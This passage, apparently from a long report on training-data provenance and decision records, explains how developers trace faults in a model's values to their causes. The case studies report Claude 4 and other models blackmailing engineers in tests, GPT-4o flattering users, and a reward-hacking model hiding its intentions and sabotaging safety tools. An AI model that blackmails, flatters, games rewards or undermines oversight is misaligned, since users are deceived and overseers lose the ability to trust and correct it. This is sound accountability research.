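The main argument compares two histories of the same item. In history A, source z generates item x. In history B, a different source generates x, and someone later labels it z. If the developer stores only the item, its label, the manifest, the run and the behavior, the files from the two histories are byte-for-byte identical. An investigator who suspects z should include the item in history A and leave it out in history B, but cannot tell which history took place. No statistical method can recover the difference, because it would get the same input in both cases.

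This could easily happen with a constitution. Suppose a medical guideline produced the missed-dose conversation, and an engineer later filed it under "Tell people the truth about risks" because it seemed to fit. If that line came under suspicion, investigators would waste time on a conversation it never produced. Chang and Zhu's remedy is to store the type of each link, so that "generated from" is distinct from "matched to." Their contract also requires:

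- hashes of the item and its content
- the source, and the policy for selecting sources
- the versions of the generator, prompt, code and any speech software, and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the generator's output varies
- whether the item passed each filter
- the manifest, training run and outputs it belongs to

Chang and Zhu tried this on a private pipeline, apparently their own company's, that makes synthetic recordings of handovers between Japanese care workers. People wrote the scenarios, models turned them into notes, checklists of facts and dialogue, and speech software read the dialogue aloud in several voices. The audit covered 113 recordings, just over an hour and a half of audio.

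The later parts of the record were nearly complete. Every recording had its transcript, note and checklist, and only one note had an empty field. Each manifest had a fixed version. Two training runs used the same 182 recordings from the first manifest, and the stored outputs of each run covered exactly the 39 recordings set aside for testing. An auditor could therefore connect the list of training items to the model's behavior without guessing.

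The earlier links were less well documented. The pipeline identified its generators by floating names, which a provider can point to a newer model at any time, so the same name may refer to different models in March and June. Because a generator can pass traits to a model trained on its output, this gap could hide the cause of a fault. The appendix by Kutasov and colleagues has a similar gap because it doesn't name the generator.

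A model had also checked whether the generated text stuck to its source, but the checking prompt had no version number. If someone had loosened its wording halfway through, nobody could tell which recordings had passed the stricter test. The recordings also lacked the version numbers of the speech software and code used to make them. One combined file obscured some of the original scenarios, and a later batch had no record of its speech-recognition check.

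Most human decisions about synthetic data come early in the chain, in the choice of scenarios, generators and prompts, so the best records in this pipeline covered the part with the fewest decisions. Other developers seem likely to have the same problem, because training software needs an exact list of items to run, while a generator can run under a name that doesn't specify its version. One small audit can't show that they do, however.

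Chang and Zhu also warn against combining different judgments about quality into one column. A single field marked "reviewed" would have hidden several differences in their own data. A speech-recognition alert was only a rough warning, and recordings with an alert stayed in the training set. The team put deliberate mistakes in other records as a test and kept those records out of training. Of the 113 recordings, 75 had a rating for realism, each from one person. People had reviewed only 12 notes for corrections and changed eight of them.

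The contract makes it possible to investigate causes but doesn't identify them, and Chang and Zhu did not measure any item's effect on a model. The contract also doesn't require a record of who chose the generator or why.

### A decision record for one prompt

Software teams already write down reasons like these in architecture decision records, short documents that give the context of a design choice, the choice itself and its consequences. Similar records seem badly needed for prompts. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public software projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the messages that accompany code changes, and some of those messages were no more informative than "Tweak prompts." Some changes introduced contradictions into a prompt, and some did not have the intended effect. The study covered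 prompts in finished applications, but a careless change to a training prompt could affect thousands of conversations before anyone noticed.

A record should therefore include a prediction as well as a reason. Marin, an open project that trains language models, already works this way. Every experiment gets its own GitHub page, with one person responsible for it and a forecast of the result. That person first does a very small trial run and estimates the cost of the full experiment. Reviewers look at both before they approve the full run, and the team adds the results to the same page afterward. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists conclusions such as "Llama3 tokenizer is the best" and links to the details, including what the tokenizer was best at.

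The hypothetical record below combines these ideas. It involves the developer from the medication example and is set a month before the team leader rewrote the judge model's rubric. The decision concerns the prompt containing a model's instructions for rewriting draft answers.

| Field | Hypothetical entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| ID and time | DR-118, February 9, 2026, 10:20, two hours before data generation starts | Software |
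| Decision point | Prompt for rewriting answers in medical conversations | Software |
| Change | Version 6 replaces version 5 and adds: "State any risk of harm in the first two sentences, before any reassurance." | Software |
| Problem | In a random sample of 300 rewritten answers, the pharmacist found 21 that buried the warning under several lines of reassurance. | Person |
| Rejected options | (1) Let the judge model discard these answers. It would mostly remove conversations with anxious users, which the model needs most. (2) Show the rewriting model the whole constitution instead of the section on honesty. In a trial, this left 17 buried warnings and tripled the cost. | Person, with trial results from software |
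| Evidence | Version 6 left 4 buried warnings in the same 300 answers. The pharmacist did not know which version had produced which answer. Nobody has tested the effect on a trained model. | Person, with links from software |
| Expected effect | On 500 test questions about medication, the trained model buries the warning in under 2% of answers, down from 6%. Refusals of harmless questions rise by at most 1 percentage point. | Person, before training |
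| Dissent | Tomasz Wrona, the pharmacist, expects the model to sound alarmist about trivial risks. He wanted to limit the rule to prescription drugs. Duarte disagreed because people also overdose on ordinary painkillers. | The person who objected, then the owner |
| Rests on | DR-73 (choice of generator) and DR-91 (judge model's rubric, which rewards frankness) | Person, with suggestions from AI |
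| Owner | Ines Duarte, head of medical data, who has authority over this prompt | Person |
| Review date | April 6, 2026, or earlier if refusals exceed the limit | Person, with a reminder from software |

Duarte could probably write this entry in half an hour, since the trials had to happen anyway. In it, she commits to numbers that could prove her wrong and admits that nobody has tested a trained model. She includes Wrona's objection in case he turns out to be right. If the model starts sounding alarmist, the next team will have a good idea where to look and an alternative to try.

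The "Rests on" field becomes useful in March, when the team leader changes the rubric to favor warmth. Answers that open with a warning may score low under the new rubric, which would undo Duarte's work. Because her record lists the old rubric in that field, software can alert her to the change before training starts.

People often leave this information out. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 decision records from 36 software projects and studied 60 of them closely. They looked for each decision's premises, meaning earlier decisions that, if reversed, would force a review of it. The records omitted 16 of the 58 premises. For example, a British government publishing system stored every revision of a document in its own database. This made sense only because the team had earlier decided to keep a local store of data, but the record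 about storing revisions did not mention that decision.

AI can help find such links. In the same study, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B found about 85% of the premises, including two thirds of the unmentioned ones, though nearly a third of its suggestions were wrong. These figures are approximate because two other AI models supplied the list of correct answers. The practical harm from missing links may be small. Sandulu and colleagues looked for decisions that were still in force even though a premise had been reversed, and found only two or three. However, their search was thorough for fewer than half of the reversed decisions.

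### What software can fill in

Tools for making synthetic data already collect many of the facts in such a record. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), on a framework from the chipmaker Nvidia, recommends keeping the starting scenarios, prompts, model names, scores and rejected examples during development, because synthetic data "is selected, not merely generated." The model names should include dated versions, or the developer will have the same trouble as Chang and Zhu. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool that attaches a provenance record to every item it generates. If the tool can't read a generator's reply, it keeps the raw reply, marks it as rejected and records the reason. An auditor can use rejected items to see what a filter removed.

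The software logs only what passes through it, so a person has to record the rest. A log will include the option Duarte tested, but not one her team considered over lunch and dropped. It also can't show what she expected, whether she understood the evidence, or who disagreed with her.

What to do is less obvious when an AI agent makes the choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents log the plans an agent rejected and how the information it looked up affected its decisions. These logs are worth having, although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its output. The record would still need a human owner to explain why the agent was allowed to decide and what anyone checked.

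### Marking reasons that AI drafted

People may well ask a language model to write the human fields too. Gupta and Feitosa (2026) note in *Context Matters* that software teams often neglect decision records because writing them is a burden. They tested AI drafts on records from 750 projects and found that the drafts came closer to the originals when the model could see earlier records, usually the last three to five. But a model that has seen only a project's history can write a reason that sounds like the team but isn't the one the team actually had.

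A transcript of the discussion is a better source. In *GADR*, da Silva and Gama (2026) present a system they built to draft records from meeting transcripts. They tested it on five real meetings, with four senior software architects and fifteen students as reviewers. It captured most of the decisions the experts had identified, and the reviewers found the drafts clear and useful. The study is small, but a draft like this at least starts from what people said, and an auditor can check it against the transcript.

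The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, have argued at length about how to mark AI's contributions, but they have a firm rule about who may sign off on a change. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person, not an AI agent, may do so, and that person must review the code and take full responsibility for it.

They have had less success with a label for AI assistance. Contributors originally had to name the AI tool and its version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, one of the developers, proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM," because naming the model gave companies free advertising and was little help to reviewers. The kernel's rules adopted the shorter label for a time, but the text online in November no longer has any label for AI assistance. Jeff Layton, another developer, had wanted to drop it altogether. According to a reply by Laurent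 Pinchart (2026), this was partly because not everyone followed the rule and nobody had made clear what the information was for. Someone in the same discussion objected that the rule penalized honest contributors, since reviewers couldn't prove that anyone else had used AI. At least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes.

David Hildenbrand, who reviews changes to Linux, probably diagnosed the problem best. He could see from the label that someone had used a language model, but he wanted to know how. One proposal in his exchange with Brauner was to add a few words about the task, such as translating a message or writing some tests. The separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* already encourage contributors to name their tools, and to include the prompts if a short set of them produced most of the code.

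A useful mark on a decision record would state which fields AI drafted, from what material, with which model and prompt, and what the owner changed. Duarte might write, "An AI model drafted the problem and the rejected options from the transcript of our February 6 meeting. I corrected the cost of the second option and wrote the rest myself." The developer should also keep the unedited draft, so that an auditor can see whether Duarte changed anything. Unlike the Linux developers, it has a good reason to name the model, because an auditor should know if the model that generated the training data also wrote the justification for using that data.

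### How records go wrong

People can invent a reason for a decision once they know how it turned out. The team leader may have chosen the warmer rubric because a manager liked it, then written in June that user research supported it. Language models make this easier because they can produce a plausible reason for almost any change when given only the change itself. The best protection is a time-stamped entry written before the training run, particularly if it includes a prediction. An auditor can also check whether the evidence cited in the entry existed on that date.

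Stock phrases are harder to prevent. If staff have to fill in eleven fields for every small edit, they will soon write "improves safety and quality" in most of them. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the entry would fit a different decision equally well. AI drafts based on earlier records could make the problem worse by repeating phrases the team already overuses.

Asking for fewer full records would help, but a developer can't always tell in advance which decisions matter, as Kutasov and colleagues found with their short rewriting request. A reasonable compromise is for software to log every change and a person to explain it in one sentence. The full form would be required only for changes to the constitution, generators, main prompts, filters and rewards, or when a reviewer asks for it.

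Even automatic logs have drawbacks. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes. They also warn that companies tend to collect as much as possible and decide later what they need, which can conflict with privacy law if the logs contain personal data. Ojewale and colleagues expect that large AI systems could generate millions of entries, so auditors will need software to search and summarize them.

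### What record-keeping does to staff

Chappidi and colleagues also have the best evidence on how people react to record-keeping. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then selected those who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until 100 had completed the full survey. The respondents lived in 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts, most with no more than five years' experience. Their organizations used algorithms for purposes such as hiring, purchasing and logistics.

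| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organization records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It still keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to check that the system works correctly or to find faults | 65% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
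| Record-keeping changed the organization | 58% |
| Employees changed their behavior | 22% |
| Employees resisted or evaded record-keeping | 23% |
| It has to record things it would prefer not to | 16% |
| It found problems in its records, such as missing details | 16% |

Of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organization, 50 described the change as positive, and some mentioned better compliance, efficiency or employee wellbeing. One respondent said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. Others had become more careful with orders and customer details. Only 15% thought their organization was failing to record something it should or would like to.

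Some employees resisted by avoiding the system because they weren't comfortable with the technology, and one respondent said that people had tried hardest to avoid it at the beginning. Others became less active or less focused at work, and one described an "Orwellian feeling." Most worryingly, some employees reportedly changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would preserve both sets of changes if the data were in the log, but it would not stop anyone from entering false figures.

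The survey covers people's impressions of many kinds of algorithm, and Chappidi and colleagues did not check those impressions against the organizations' records. It also isn't about AI training, so the percentages may not apply to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. Engineers there already log their experiments because they need the results, and they might mind a decision record less than a purchasing clerk minds a new form. But a decision record exposes them more, because it ties a named person's judgment to something that could later hurt people.

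Nearly half of the respondents' organizations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, so employees have good reason to be guarded. A team leader will make vague predictions if she expects her manager to count the mistaken ones, and a pharmacist may keep his objection to himself. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organizations limit how they use such records to monitor employees. A developer could promise to keep decision records out of performance reviews, except in cases of dishonesty. It can't promise to keep them out of lawsuits, and its lawyers may advise everyone to write less.

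## Tracing a fault in a model's values to a decision

When a model starts to behave badly, its developer may have hundreds of decision records and no idea which one to open. An investigator first has to learn enough about the behavior to narrow the search. A sensible order of work is:

1. Define the behavior precisely enough to count it. "Too soothing" is hard to count, but "tells users that a double dose is safe" is easy.
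2. Date its onset by running the same test on earlier versions of the model.
3. Find where it is concentrated, such as in one product, language or group of users.
4. List the decisions from that period that could explain it.
5. Test them, ideally by undoing one decision, repeating the training and checking whether the behavior goes away.
6. Check later models for inheritance, since the developer may have trained them on the faulty model's output.

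Few developers have published an investigation detailed enough to compare with this list. One of the fullest accounts concerns OpenAI's models, which developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI could now measure the habit and roughly date its start, though it may have begun earlier.

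The numbers did not look alarming at the time. They rose again with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and OpenAI then found that the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise." Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many as everywhere else:

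(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This ratio doesn't show that training was at fault, because the prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who pick a nerdy chatbot may well talk about fantasy games more than others do. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning. With help from Codex, its coding agent, staff compared answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it favored answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

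OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favoring creatures. A fair coin would land heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only about once in 75 tries, so the preference is unlikely to be chance.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it still had to explain the goblins elsewhere. It tracked mentions over the course of training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Later training may have spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

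OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

The explanation is persuasive, but OpenAI does not report the most direct experiment, which is retraining the model without the Nerdy reward and changing nothing else. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this shows only how the prompt affected the model in use, so it does not test the reward's effect in training. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data together, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, that would not show which change was responsible.

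A controlled study makes the spread more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 versions of two small open models, each under one system prompt and on one of four habits, including mentioning goblins. A habit tended to spread to other prompts when the training prompt kept the model close to its default character, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. The further the training prompt took the model from that character, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

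The model's earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. Across three training prompts, goblin mentions were on average 63.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under other prompts. The gap was only 4.8 points when the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt. If large models work similarly, the goblins in GPT-5.5's general fine-tuning data could easily have made a habit confined to certain prompts appear under all of them.

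### What a record could have added

About four months passed between the first goblin count and the end of the Nerdy personality. A decision record for the Nerdy reward could probably have shortened that time. In November, an investigator looking for recent decisions about tone would have found the reward on a short list. If the record had included a prediction, such as "no change in style outside the Nerdy prompt," someone would have had a reason to test it during training. Finding the cause earlier might also have kept the goblins out of GPT-5.5, especially if the records showed which models had supplied its fine-tuning data.

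But nobody at OpenAI decided to reward goblins. An honest entry would have described a plan to reward playful language, and a reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with it. The preference for creatures was visible only in the scores, so a log of every scored answer was more useful here than a record of anyone's reasons. A preference can also be much harder to spot in the scores. In Kim and Choi's experiments on hidden traits, the part of the reward that transmitted the judge's preference made up only a few percent of the variation in the judge's scores.

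### Claude's blackmail and the missing examples

Anthropic had to explain a more serious fault, the Claude 4 models' willingness to blackmail engineers in tests. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed them in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web (2026) reports similar behavior in other companies' models, with rates of 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. An error specific to Anthropic's rewards is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

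The onset was harder to date than that of the goblins. In its *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time, so it had no equivalent assessment of earlier models for comparison. Kutasov and colleagues started from three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude behave well was accidentally rewarding this behavior.
- Other training, such as practice at difficult tasks, had generalized badly.
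- Safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of Claude using tools to act on its own. They think that in the blackmail test, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the related idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models learn to misbehave from text about misbehaving AI.

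Several experiments fit this conclusion. In a related test of whether Claude would sabotage research, it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI before teaching it to chat. Misbehavior fell significantly, even though none of the stories targeted the test scenarios.

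To check whether the rewards had caused the misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of their post-training, using mostly alignment data, on a smaller model. Misbehavior fell slightly, then leveled off. In further reinforcement learning runs from four starting points, the models that began with better behavior remained better behaved than the others. If the rewards had reinforced blackmail, these runs should have made it more common.

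This is good evidence against the first hypothesis. It is weaker against the second, because the reinforcement learning runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, not the other suspected tasks. The evidence for the third comes largely from remedies that worked, and a remedy can work without revealing the cause, as aspirin does for headaches. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

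If they are right, the fault was the omission of agentic examples from the training data. Chat data was enough while people mostly used Claude for chat, but it stopped being enough when users gave Claude tools. This could happen without anyone making a new decision. A log of decisions would list the datasets Anthropic included, but it would mention agentic examples only if someone had proposed them and been turned down.

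People can use records to find an omission like this only if the records include the assumptions behind a decision. Suppose the developers had stated in the entry for the safety data that it "rests on" most people using the model for chat. Launching a product that acts on its own would then have been a reason to reopen the decision. But somebody has to think to write the assumption down. An auditor could also compare the list of things a model can do with the list of situations in its safety training, and ask about the gaps.

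Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the wider fault may remain. When Anthropic tested frontier models, including its own, in new simulations in summer 2026, it still found agentic misbehavior.

### Changes that were harmful only together

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

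Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a frank reply 2 points more than a flattering one, while two new signals favor the flattering reply, user ratings by 1.5 points and another signal by 1 point. The frank reply still scores higher if only one of the new signals is added, but the flattering reply scores half a point higher if both are.

If a fault appears only when two changes are combined, an investigator who adds them to the old model one at a time would conclude that neither causes it. One who removes them from the new model one at a time would conclude that each does, since removing either cures the fault. To be certain, the investigator would have to test every combination of changes, and the number of combinations rises from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

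The decision to release the update is much easier to trace. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call." It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

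A decision record for the release would have preserved the testers' doubts as dissent. It could not have shown that the doubts were justified, but it might have prompted someone to ask what would count as "off," and a specific answer would have given OpenAI something to test before launch.

Faults introduced after training can be quicker to test because the developer can undo the change. In February 2025, users noticed that the public system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer attributed the change to a new employee, and the company reversed it (Fortune, 2025).

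Grok had a worse failure in July of that year, when it called itself "MechaHitler." According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced the failure to a code update that accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. A record of why engineers made the update might not have mentioned those instructions, but a log of the full prompt that reached the model would have included them.

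Sometimes the relevant decision is about a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that some of Anthropic's models attacked outside systems during evaluations. The company then found that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, though they had been told it was a simulation.

### Undoing a decision

The most direct test of a decision made during training is an ablation, like those Kutasov and colleagues ran on the steps of their pipeline. They say such tests are now routine at Anthropic. If they suspect a particular reinforcement learning environment, for example, they train with and without it. They then look for a fix that also works on tests unlike the training data, and watch for side effects when they apply it to a full-scale model.

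In the medication case, the developer would need to retrain more than once with each rubric, because random differences in starting values and example order produce different models even from identical data. The developer would also need the original data, prompts and settings, so a broken provenance chain can make the experiment impossible.

Retraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, so researchers usually work with smaller models or parts of the pipeline. They can save more time by first finding the stage where the fault arose. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes two Gemini models that were fine-tuned on Gemini's usual examples straight after pretraining, without the later stages. On most safety tests they behaved much like the finished products. To the team's surprise, reinforcement learning seemed to contribute little, so someone looking for a fault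 in those models could reasonably start with the fine-tuning examples.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, can also suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or Chinese. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes how Anthropic investigated this with a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. Before one Russian reply, the tool's output repeatedly included the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. A search of the training data then found examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in their original language.

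### Emergent misalignment

Looking for the cause of a fault in data on the same subject can fail badly because of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in general. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on buggy code or incorrect medical advice and then got harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same data had no comparable effect.

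One explanation is that a model has learned many characters from its pretraining data, including villains. Training on bad advice could teach it thousands of separate wrong answers, but it may be easier for the model to become more like a character who would give bad advice. That character's opinions could then affect the model's answers on other subjects.

Something similar can happen in ordinary development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do these things. Zhao and colleagues note that such cheating can persist even when prompts explicitly forbid it.

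The context of the training data can matter as much as its content. In the early experiments with buggy code, models did not become misaligned when the prompt explained that the code was for educational purposes. A developer might therefore change a model's character by deleting one sentence from a training prompt, and accurately record the deletion as a small edit to save space.

Suppose that, in the medication example, a few thousand conversations with dangerous dosing advice got past the judge model's filter. The trained model might then make sinister remarks about politics or money. An investigator who read only the decision records on those subjects would miss the cause, which is in the dosing conversations.

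### Influence functions

A developer can't retrain a model once for each of a million examples. Influence functions estimate what would happen instead. Let φ be a score for the behavior under investigation, such as how strongly the model favors harmful answers. The influence of training example *m* is the rate at which φ changes as that example gets more weight in training:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, z_m)

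Here w_m is the weight given to the example z_m, θ\* is the trained model's weights, and ℓ is the penalty for predicting the example badly. The gradient, ∇, gives the change in a quantity for a small change in each of the model's weights. The Hessian, H, describes how quickly the gradient of the total penalty changes as the model's weights change.

At the end of ideal training, the pulls of all the examples on the model balance out. Extra weight on one example shifts the model by −H⁻¹∇ℓ to a new balance. Multiplying this shift by ∇φ gives the effect on the behavior.

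Suppose a model has a single parameter, with ∇ℓ = −3, H = 4 and ∇φ = 2. Training on the example increases the parameter because a higher value reduces the example's penalty. The influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, so increasing the example's weight in training by 0.01 would raise the behavior score by about 0.015.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, but the training of large models doesn't get that far. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would also have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it with methods such as EK-FAC, or leave it out and just check whether an example's gradient points in the same direction as the behavior's gradient. The estimates therefore need to be tested, usually by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining.

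Paulo and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They trained 12 versions for each filtering experiment to average out random variation. Another model then judged their answers to 44 mostly unrelated questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | about 45% |
| A random fifth removed | almost unchanged |
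| The most influential fifth removed | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |

The estimates contain some information, since two ways of removing the same amount of data produced results nearly 15 points apart. But the model remained badly misaligned in every case, so no small group of examples was responsible. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so an auditor who read the data and deleted the worst advice might have achieved little.

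A training example's influence also depends on the model. Scores calculated from one model helped filter data for another, but less than the second model's own scores did. A list of dangerous examples from an investigation of one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor.

Some newer methods are designed to use less computation or give more specific results. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes comparing examples through the model's internal representations instead of all its weights, and identifying individual words as well as whole examples. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* examines a fault that nobody had planted. An OLMo 2 model refused harmful requests until preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri (2026)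 report that removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced this behavior by 63%, while switching which answer counted as better reduced it by 78%.

Outsiders could investigate OLMo because, as its developer Ai2 points out, Ai2 publishes the individual answers in its preference data. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method for predicting what a model will learn from such data before training on it. Goodfire found, for example, that preference training would make OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. As with the goblins, nobody would have thought to test for that.

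### When deleting the data changes nothing

The results with OLMo 2 are better than most. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied everyday behaviors of a newer OLMo model, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained language like "your feelings are valid," yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say it less. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which filtering reduced.

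One of their methods did work on a test where the cause was known. When they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, an AI judge found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the emergent misalignment. Influence functions did only slightly better than chance on this test. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the other habits as part of an assistant's character, which almost any fine-tuning would bring out. Even training on coding problems alone produced them to some extent. The experiments used a lightweight version of fine-tuning on 1% of the original data, so the full process might give different results.

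Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* describes a better test for habits that a model inherits from its generator. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a version of Anthropic's scenario. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts that had been used for OLMo. It acquired both habits when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both largely disappeared when the researchers used the answers from OLMo's original data, which other companies' models had generated.

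About 5% of the prompts led to roleplay, and replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts removed the blackmail. Replacing its answers to the 7% that mentioned dates removed the confusion about the year. But deleting those prompts altogether did almost nothing, because the model still picked up the habits from the rest of Gemini's answers.

Conmy repeated the blackmail experiment with open models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. A Gemma model that blackmailed nearly every time generated the training data for a Nemotron model. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two models come from different families.

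| Training data for the student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with another model's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |

If the investigators had stopped after deleting the roleplay prompts, they would have concluded that roleplay had nothing to do with blackmail. A successful replacement alone might not show that the old answers taught bad behavior, since the new ones could have taught good behavior. Google DeepMind therefore ran the experiment in reverse and found that using Gemini's answers for only the roleplay prompts, and OLMo's data for everything else, was enough to produce the blackmail.

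In the medication case, investigators who suspect the generator should therefore have a different model answer the same medical prompts and retrain on its answers, then do the same with the original generator and different prompts. They can do this only if the developer kept the prompts, including any hidden instructions it deleted before training, as well as the finished conversations.

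## Auditing the record from outside

A developer's own investigators can look up almost anything, but an outside auditor starts with the files the developer provides. A developer that wants to appear careful can provide very orderly files, so the auditor must check whether decision records are true and complete before using them to judge a model's safety.

Financial auditors check a company's books in two directions. They pick entries and look for the invoices behind them, which exposes invented transactions. They also pick invoices and look for the matching entries, which exposes omitted ones. Training records need both checks, because a developer could describe care it never took or leave out a decision it regrets.

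### Five tests of a record

| Test | What the auditor does | Finding that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Work back from a behavior | Picks something the released model does and asks for the training items, prompts and decisions that could lie behind it | The trail ends before it reaches a person, or leads to data that was not in the training run |
| Work forward from a decision | Picks an entry and looks for its effects in the code, data and test results | The change never reached the pipeline, or nobody ran the promised test |
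| Compare entries with other evidence | Checks dates, versions and figures against code history, manifests and logs | Someone wrote the entry after training but dated it before, or the figures don't match |
| Interview the owners | Questions the people named in the entry, one at a time | The owner can't explain the choice, or says that someone else made it |
| Look for missing entries | Lists changes from other sources and looks for their records | The developer changed a generator, main prompt, filter or reward without an entry |

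The auditor should choose what to test, since a developer that picks its own examples will pick well-documented ones.

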